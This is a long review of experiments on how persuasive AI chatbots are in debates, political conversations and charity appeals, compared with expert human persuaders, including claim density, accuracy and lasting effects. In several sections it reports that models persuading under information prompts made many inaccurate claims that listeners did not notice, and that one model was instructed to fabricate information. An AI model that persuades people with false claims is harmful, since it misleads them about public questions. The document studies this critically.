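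DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated rounds (85%) against cases that people had written, with Google's Gemini as the judge. It did not face a live human debater. It won nine of ten rounds arguing against a plan and eight of ten arguing for one. When Roush and colleagues had other models judge the same transcripts, DeepDebater won 80% of the rounds with Claude as the judge and 83% with GPT-4.1. The 83% is puzzling, because 16 wins out of 20 would be 80% and 17 would be 85%.

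The models' verdicts mostly matched, but people might have judged differently. In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan collected, four models acting as judges picked the second debater as the winner 62% of the time on average, while human annotators did so 37% of the time. In debates between an AI and a person, the second debater was the AI. A similar leaning in DeepDebater's judges would inflate its win rate. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) guards against this by scoring debates with both an automated judge and three experienced human judges, who decide by majority.

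Five debate coaches compared three of DeepDebater's arguments for the benefits of a plan with three written by humans, without knowing which were which. They rated the system's arguments higher for quality (4.32 against 3.65 out of 5) and for factual accuracy (4.45 against 3.98). This is reasonable evidence that it can write good components of a case. The paper's title also calls the system "superpersuasive", but there is much less evidence for that, since Roush and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

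### What a verdict measures

A verdict is one person's comparison of two performances, so it can show a difference between them even when nobody's opinion changes. It also has no ceiling like the one that limited Project Debater to 21% of the audience. The only guidance for the human judges in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* was that both sides had an equal burden of proof, which implies that they should assess the arguing and set aside their own views. It is uncertain how far people can do this, because Belluzzo and colleagues found a link between verdict and opinion.

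Neither measure shows which side was correct. Suppose that every motion in the Llama debates had a correct answer, and that the model argued for it half the time. The model could have reached its reported 51.2% win rate by winning every debate in which it was right and 2.4% of the others, in which case the raters would have picked the correct side 98.8% of the time. It could also have reached the same win rate by winning 2.4% of the debates in which it was right and all of the others, in which case the raters would have picked the correct side 1.2% of the time. Because the raters' opinions moved toward the sides they had named as winners, the debates would have brought them closer to the truth in the first case and taken them further from it in the second.

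## Large experiments in which an AI argues one side to a listener

In the largest persuasion experiments, an AI argues one side of a question to one person at a time, with no opposing debater or audience. Researchers then compare the participants' final opinions with those of a control group. This is less like a debate, but it is much cheaper to repeat, so researchers can change one feature of the persuader at a time to see which ones matter.

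Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 language models argue one side to a listener. Their three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, which let them test whether the most persuasive models were also accurate.

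### How the conversations worked

Each participant read statements about a political issue, rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The 707 issues included a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. The model then argued for a position the researchers had fixed in advance, whether or not the participant already agreed with it.

Conversations lasted between 2 and 10 turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes, although participants were paid the same if they left after two turns. Participants then rated the same statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Excluding the first set of conversations, which used only ten issues, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

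Some participants read a 200-word message by the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o had an effect 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and the conversation's effect was 3.6 points larger. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller project, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

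The advantage of conversation may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first experiment a month later, those who had talked with GPT-4o were still 3.2 points ahead of the control group, and those who had only read its message were 3.0 points ahead. The effect of the conversation had shrunk by almost two thirds and that of the message by about half. These estimates are rough and are consistent with a lasting difference of up to two points in favor of either the conversation or the message.

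### Model size and training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the computation used in its initial training on text. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The smallest model, a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved people 1.2 points, barely distinguishable from zero. The largest version of Llama moved them 8.7 points.

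Developers train models further after this initial stage, for example to make them better at conversation, and differences in this later training could be mistaken for effects of scale. The researchers therefore gave a set of open models the same conversational training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was still associated with a gain of 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the association was weak and uncertain (0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85).

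Later training can make a large difference to a model's persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were equally large. They estimated that training a model with 100 times the computation used for the largest current models would add only 3.2 points. This estimate extends a straight line far beyond the data, so it is more useful for comparison than for prediction. Choosing replies with a model trained to predict attitude change also increased persuasion, while using personal data about the listener added less than half a point.

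### Which strategies worked

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts in each conversation. The basic prompt just told it to be as persuasive as it could, and the others described particular strategies. The table compares each strategy with the basic prompt across all three experiments. The last column covers only the third experiment, which used the newest models.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Difference from the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
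|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Any mixture of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Rhetorical methods from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Showing that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | No particular strategy | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Personal experiences and narratives | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Linking the position to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
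| Deep canvassing | Drawing out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt (10.60 points versus 8.34). Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Deep canvassing was developed for human campaigners talking with voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may work less well for an AI, perhaps because people think an AI has less empathy. The result therefore doesn't show that human canvassers would do better by presenting facts instead.

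### Claim density and persuasion

The most persuasive strategies also tended to produce the most fact-checkable claims per conversation, a measure called claim density. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts to compare.

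There were clear exceptions. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive. In the first set of conversations, the debate prompt produced about three fewer claims than the information prompt but was slightly more persuasive. The type of claim presumably matters, since a statistic about how many people support a policy can be checked but gives people little reason to support it.

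The persuasive effect of an extra claim also seems to vary. In the second set of conversations, all with GPT-4o, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the basic prompt and 2.65 points more persuasion, or about 0.41 points per extra claim. In the third experiment, it produced 17.5 more claims and 2.81 points more persuasion, or 0.16 points per extra claim. Later claims may persuade listeners less than earlier ones, though the two comparisons used different models.

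To estimate how much claim density explains overall, the researchers compared three statistical models of people's final attitudes. The baseline used their starting attitudes and which experiment they were in. The second added the claim density expected from each condition, meaning each combination of model, training, prompt and use of personal data. The third also added the attitude change expected from each condition, which sets an upper limit on what the conditions can explain. If $R^2$ is the share of variation in final attitudes that a model accounts for, then the share due to claim density is

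$$\frac{R^2_{\text{claims}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{limit}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions overall, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves. These figures don't apply to differences between individual people, most of which come from what each person thought beforehand.

These results also don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence might also make the model's replies longer, better organized or more confident, and any of these could make them more persuasive. The evidence for claim density is still better than an ordinary correlation, because several different changes to the persuader raised density and persuasion together.

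### How accurate the claims were

Checking almost half a million claims by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers automated the work. GPT-4o identified the claims in each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate.

Two professional fact-checkers tested this procedure on 198 messages. Their counts of claims correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.84. The two sets of ratings therefore agreed closely on which messages were more accurate, but this is weaker support for the exact percentages, because scoring every claim ten points too low would produce the same correlation. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the newer models.

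Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate, and the average rating was 77 out of 100. The next table shows how the information prompt changed accuracy in the third experiment. The last column gives each model's overall persuasive effect in the version its developer released.

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, information prompt | Accurate, other prompts | Accurate, information prompt | Persuasive effect (points) |
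|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | 9.1 |

The percentages don't show how many more inaccurate claims listeners heard, but multiplying the average number of claims by the average accuracy gives a rough count. Under the information prompt, the number of accurate claims the March version of GPT-4o made per conversation more than doubled, from about 7 to 17, and the number of inaccurate claims rose about fivefold, from about 2 to between 10 and 11.

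Listeners didn't seem to notice the drop in accuracy. The information prompt raised their average rating of how informative the conversation was from 71 to 80 out of 100 with this model, and from 66 to 75 with Grok-3, even though fewer than half of Grok-3's claims were accurate under that prompt.

Comparisons between models within one experiment are more reliable than the exact accuracy figures. The August version of GPT-4o was 82% accurate under ordinary prompts in the second experiment and 90% accurate in the third, which drew on the same list of issues. Something other than the model must have changed, perhaps the sources that the automated checker found. But accuracy fell under the information prompt in both experiments, and for GPT-4.5 as well as GPT-4o.

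The researchers also selected 500 conversations held under the conditions that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

### Whether false claims cause the extra persuasion

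These results show a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy among the newest models and prompts, but it could arise even if lying has no persuasive advantage. Suppose a model can recall ten true and relevant facts about a tax. If its instructions call for twenty-five claims, it has to add fifteen that it recalls poorly or makes up. The extra claims may make it more persuasive, but they will also make it less accurate. A model that could recall twenty-five true facts might be just as persuasive without making anything up.

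The open models with identical conversational training support this explanation. The larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so more persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Grok-3 made the most inaccurate claims in the third experiment, but GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o were more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of falsehood more directly by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points (P = 0.006) and lowered persuasion by a non-significant 0.73 points (P = 0.157). The second P value implies a 95% interval of about −1.7 to +0.3, so telling the model to fabricate probably did not make it much more persuasive, if at all.

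But the test was weak because the instruction barely changed what the model did. Conversations under the information prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims, so a rise of 2.5 percentage points means roughly one more false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if each false claim had been unusually persuasive, so few extra ones would have had an effect that was very hard to detect. A better test would compare two sets of arguments with the same number of claims, one mostly true and one mostly false.

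A second analysis comes closer to this comparison by using all the conditions. Let $N$ be the average number of claims in a condition and $F$ the average number that were inaccurate. The researchers modelled the average attitude shift as

$$\text{shift} = \alpha + \beta N + \gamma F.$$

$\gamma$ measures how much persuasion changes when a false claim replaces a true one, which raises $F$ by one and leaves $N$ the same. It was not significantly above zero in any of the experiments. Conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

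False claims could still have persuaded people. Adding a false claim, rather than substituting it for a true one, raises both $N$ and $F$, so the expected change is $\beta + \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is zero, an added false claim is expected to persuade as much as an added true one. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, says that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. A persuader that has run out of true claims could still gain by inventing false ones, unless listeners are better at discounting them than these results suggest.

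It is also unclear whether an honest model could be as persuasive as the most persuasive ones. In the third experiment, every model that averaged more than 20 claims under the information prompt had an accuracy of 72% or less, so the researchers had no example of a model that made many claims and was also very accurate.

### Persuading voters about candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran related experiments before national elections, and their results agree with much of the findings above. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to be respectful, rely on facts and adapt its arguments to the person's political preferences. Support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points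 on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

The model had more influence on people who opposed its candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the US think tank AEI, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Effects in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections were about three times as large as in the United States, according to Science in Poland. In Massachusetts, conversations about a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs shifted opinion by more than 10 points. A plausible reason for this larger shift is that most Americans had already heard much more about Harris and Trump than about psychedelics policy.

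These experiments also linked persuasion to factual content. Of 27 strategies that Lin and colleagues looked for in the conversations, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. When they prevented the model from using facts, its effect fell by 78%, according to Science in Poland. This is more direct evidence than the correlation with claim density, because the researchers controlled whether the model could use facts. But a model that can't mention facts may also produce worse arguments in other ways, so the 78% may overstate how much the facts contributed.

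Most of the models' claims were accurate. In all three countries, however, models made more inaccurate claims when they promoted the right-leaning candidate, despite instructions to rely on facts. In 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, Rand suggests that this comes from the internet text used to train the models, which may contain more inaccurate claims from the right than from the left. The difference could also depend partly on which facts favour each candidate, or on the sources used to check the claims.

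The gap matters for experiments that assign sides at random, because having a model argue each side equally often doesn't ensure that it has equally good material for both. An average accuracy rate can hide a large difference in accuracy between the sides. That difference doesn't show which candidate deserved to win, because someone can support a reasonable choice with bad evidence.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (publisher's press release, Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). That might have made them more guarded than someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question about an election. But they had also agreed to talk about politics for a study, while many voters would just close the chat.

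### Newer models and campaign videos

A later benchmark supports the finding that AI can shift opinions but casts doubt on the advice to fill conversations with facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, which all came out after the 19-model study. The study covered only two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

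Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported the side argued to them, instead of averaging positions on a scale, so their effects are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the first experiment, conversations about tuition raised support by 20.3 percentage points compared with a group that watched an unrelated video. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case raised support by 13.5 points.

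The comparison with campaign advertisements favours the AI for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its arguments. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a minute, and the chatbot could answer objections. The comparison shows that a conversation with an AI can be more persuasive than a typical campaign advertisement, but not that an AI can be more persuasive than a person given the same amount of time to talk.

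The minimum wage result is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead compared the AI's effect of 13.6 points with an effect of 9.7 points from an earlier experiment, which fell to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Only the tuition comparison randomly assigned people within one experiment to a human video or an AI.

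Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments. In the second, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, and the effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position. Only participants who initially opposed that position heard the case for it, and they may have been easier to persuade than those who heard the conservative case.

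Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the 19-model study and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, the effect on the minimum wage was 14.0 points with the information prompt and 13.7 with a plain prompt. On tuition, it was 15.8 points with the information prompt and 18.4 with the plain one. Results differed between models. The information prompt reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7.

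The fall for GPT models is better established than the gains for the others. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 dropped from 17.1 points to 12.7 under the information prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 gained less than one point each. Each of these figures has a standard error of a little over one point, so gains that small could easily be chance.

GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten features, including how prominent named sources and numbers were. The ratings for sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact their representative, had the strongest positive association, and openly rebutting the participant had the strongest negative one. Chen and colleagues caution that these are only correlations. A chatbot may ask people to act once they have started to agree, and may argue back mainly when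 they resist.

The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not the number or accuracy of its claims, so they don't directly contradict the earlier results on claim density and can't show whether the newer models are still less accurate when they are more persuasive. But they cast doubt on whether asking for more facts will make every model more persuasive, especially since the same instruction made one GPT model more persuasive in spring 2025 and another less persuasive in the autumn.

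## AI against trained and professional persuaders

A skilled person with time to prepare and a financial incentive to win is a harder opponent for a chatbot than a one-minute campaign video. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against such people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Hackenburg also led the 19-model study, which used much of the same method. The researchers posted their results in June 2026. In November, they added a long-term follow-up and revised the title to limit its claim of an AI win to text-based dialogue.

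### The human persuaders

For a baseline, the researchers recruited 132 ordinary people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had also held a tournament to find the most persuasive Prolific workers. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive in each round advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to compete against the AI, and 87 took part.

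The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, 11 were continental champions, and on average they had competed for almost nine years. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public over their careers.

The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed within their own groups for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 times their persuasiveness relative to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. The table shows how each group prepared and performed.

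| Group | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
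| Canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The canvassers had the most experience and the highest pay, but they had no practice on the website and normally work by talking to people. Their result is therefore better evidence about canvassers who have to type than about canvassers in general. The debaters were a harder test for the AI because they also chose the topics.

### The conversations and the AI's lead

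Persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten statements about UK policy, for example that the country should keep the monarchy or that it should raise the state pension age. A website then matched them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for the control group, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. They exchanged text messages, typically for seven turns and 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all were told to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in the 19-model study.

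The debaters chose the statements by vote, picking those they expected to argue for most persuasively, and every other group used the same list. This helped the debaters. Because persuaders argued only for the listed positions, the experiments don't show how well people or models would have made other cases, such as the one against the monarchy.

The AI's average effect across the three policy experiments was about 12.9 points, and the debaters achieved roughly two thirds of that. All four leads in the table use this average. The AI did better than its average in the debaters' own experiment, where it led them by 6.0 points. Its effect was around 14 points in the two experiments with debaters, so it must have been below 12.9 in the one with canvassers, and its lead over the canvassers there was probably smaller than 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues still concluded that the AI beat every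 group after allowing for differences between the experiments.

A few people could have been as good as the AI even if the average person was not. The researchers made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, and the highest was 9.9 points, against an AI average of 13.9 in the same experiments. But each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the scores were noisy, and the statistical method pulled them toward the group's average. This would also lower the estimate for an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. If all the persuaders had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have looked better by chance, so three is no evidence that anyone was better, though it doesn't completely rule out one very gifted person.

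The AI was ahead on all ten statements, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who started out opposed. The lead was 8.7 points for someone whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room on the scale to move toward the persuader.

### Coaching the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back to see whether they could improve by studying the AI that had beaten them, as players of some board games have done. Forty-three returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript.

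The debaters' messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the estimated gain from coaching was only 1.0 point and could easily have been due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI in this second experiment was still 4.1 points ahead.

The 54% increase amounted to only about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that debaters went from roughly 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The AI made about 37. Eight hours of coaching taught the debaters to argue a little more like the AI, but no one can type ten times as much in the same conversation.

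### Slowing the AI down

In the same experiment, the researchers tested an AI constrained to write at human length and speed, aiming for about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the unconstrained AI's had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

Delaying the messages was easy, but models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore adjusted the instruction each day to make the overall average come out right. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far and $p_t$ is the share of the conversations already collected, the next target is

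$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The new target for the remaining 60% is $(51 - 0.4 \times 60)/0.6 = 45$ words.

The constraint removed the AI's lead. The difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the ordinary AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one. So the AI beat expert debaters in these conversations because it could write far more, and far faster, than they could.

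The constrained AI was still a capable persuader, since it tied with debaters who had competed for years, had done about 16 hours of paid preparation and had already argued the same ten cases. It was also still following an instruction to supply a lot of information, which may suit a 300-word message better than a 50-word one. It might have beaten the debaters if its instructions had been written for short messages.

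### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it can fit more facts into a conversation. Their evidence is that the average number of claims in each condition predicted its average persuasive effect ($R^2$ = 0.89). If they are right, the 19-model study's finding on claim density extends from differences between models to differences between models and people.

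The effects of the constraint give some support to this explanation. The constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuadees' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7, and they found the constrained AI more humanlike.

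But the $R^2$ comes from only 13 averages. If they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.97. The researchers also report an $R^2$ of 0.89 within the human groups, but the two experiments behind this analysis had only four such groups.

Counting only accurate claims made the prediction less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.75. If false claims had no persuasive effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. However, the same calculation gives this $R^2$ an interval from about 0.36 to 0.92, which overlaps heavily with the interval for all claims, so the difference is weak evidence that false claims helped persuade people.

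The constraint also changed the messages' length, speed and number of claims at the same time, so any of these could have caused the fall. Someone who waits a minute and a half for two sentences may lose interest, and a short message has less room to explain why a fact matters.

The reported figures allow a rough check of the claim-density explanation. The researchers related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling has the same effect. Debaters made about 3 claims and the AI about 37, a difference of 3.6 doublings, and the AI's lead over them in that experiment was 6.0 points. If the number of claims explained the whole lead, each doubling would add about 1.7 points. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 0.6 of a doubling, which predicts a gain of 1.0 points, the same as the estimated gain. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably,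 so the coaching result doesn't count against the explanation.

The constrained AI fits this pattern less well. It made about 12 claims, compared with the coached debaters' 4 to 5, and at the same rate it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive than they were. The estimated difference was zero, and the upper end of its interval, 1.6, was below that prediction. The human debaters may have chosen or explained their claims better, or the AI's brevity and delay may have hurt it for reasons unrelated to claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed individual conversations with the constrained AI included, they similarly estimated that people were about 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, although this was not quite significant (interval −0.1 to 3.0).

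To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test an AI that writes long messages slowly, another that writes short messages instantly, and a third that writes long messages instantly but includes few facts. The experiments so far establish that the AI's lead depends on writing much more text, much faster, than the human persuaders. The facts in that text plausibly account for most of the lead, but the evidence for this is mainly correlational.

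### False claims and the feeling of being informed

An automated system with web search rated the accuracy of the persuaders' claims. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

Persuadees barely noticed false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and how strongly the persuadee felt lied to was 0.05, so the share of false claims accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in that feeling. Errors in the automated ratings would have weakened the correlation, but only very large errors could reduce a strong correlation to 0.05, and a similar rating system in the 19-model study agreed well with professional fact-checkers.

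False claims were also as strongly associated with feeling informed as true claims were. Conversations with many false claims tend to have many claims of every kind, so the association may partly reflect conversation length. Still, feeling informed seems to be a poor guide to whether a persuadee learned anything true.

Most people don't know the correct pension statistic and have no reason to look it up for a study, so it isn't surprising that they fail to catch a wrong one in a 14-minute chat. The hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on an opponent who points out the false claim, and these conversations had no opponent.

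Someone persuaded by an AI wouldn't necessarily have been better informed without it, because human campaigners also mislead people. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the overall effect on public knowledge depends on how truthful AI persuasion is compared with the persuasion it replaces. Judging by their figures, that effect would differ between AI models.

### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Earlier research had found that persuasion's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave persuadees a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6,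 instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is well established (interval 6.4 to 15.1). The paper's claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective is much less certain, because the denominator of that ratio is the canvassers' effect, which could have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence.

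Persuadees also rated the AI higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including appeals to emotion and help with planning how to act, although the AI's instructions covered only one of the seven. People who liked a conversation may have rated everything about it more highly, so these ratings are not good evidence of which technique worked.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the paper overstates this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may have little in common with ordinary donations. The firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, while persuadees in the experiment could give away at most £1, which they had only just received. The result shows that the AI's advantage wasn't confined to answers on a scale, but it is weak evidence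 about who would raise more money on a doorstep.

### What remained after months

Most experiments on AI persuasion end within minutes of the conversation. In the 19-model study and the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month, but Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand's estimate of around half for Britain.

In their November revision, Hackenburg and colleagues report that after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept about 15% of its effect and the humans about 5%, and the AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

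In the long run, the AI's effect was 1.5 points larger than the human effect, a small difference compared with the lead people usually quote. This difference is more informative than the ratio of almost five to one, which is misleading because the human effect is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the ratio enormously.

Opinions seem to move back toward their starting point quickly at first and then more slowly. If the AI's effect had shrunk by the same percentage each month, reaching 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months, between 68% and 83% of it would have remained after the first month. The one-month studies found that only a third to a half remained. They used other models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

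A short-lived effect can still matter if it comes at the right time, such as two days before a vote. For a campaign that wants to make a lasting change to what people believe about immigration or the monarchy, a shift of two points after six months is modest for a quarter of an hour of someone's full attention, although it may be more than most other methods achieve.

### Whether the lead would hold elsewhere

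Reactions to the June version differed mostly over how far to generalize the finding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted it for text. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) called the results "definitive" and described the limits that brought the AI down to human level as artificial.

Limits on message length and speed are artificial in a text chat, but similar limits apply whenever people speak. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, one of the AI's 294-word messages would take two minutes to say, and the listener would probably interrupt. An AI that talks would lose much of the speed advantage that accounted for its lead in the experiments.

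The researchers tested only text, and they acknowledge that people might do better or worse by voice, video or face to face. They note that earlier studies found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages, and none from adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations. Those findings are evidence against the suggestion that human warmth would offset the AI's advantage, but they don't address whether the AI might be less persuasive if it had to speak at a speed people can follow.

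Human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text. This affected the debaters most, because they had spent eight hours on research and then had to retype their findings in every conversation. With a file of ready-made paragraphs, they could have sent messages nearly as long and as fast as the AI's, which might have closed much of the gap if the AI's advantage comes from sending more text faster. The rule prevented debaters from pasting in arguments written by an AI, but campaigns use scripts and templates, so in practice the AI would often face people who have them.

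The persuadees were strangers who had agreed to talk and were paid about £12 an hour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that success in studies does not turn into persuasion in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that for mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

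The objection applies to humans too, since canvassers also have to find someone who will listen. The difficulty of finding listeners limits how many minds an AI could change, but it doesn't show that a person would change more of them in the same conversation. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

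Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, but is judging a much wider ability than the experiments tested, one that includes building relationships, shaping the opinions of whole populations and deceiving people. A model could beat debaters in a short chat and still be poor at most of these, so the ranking doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments.

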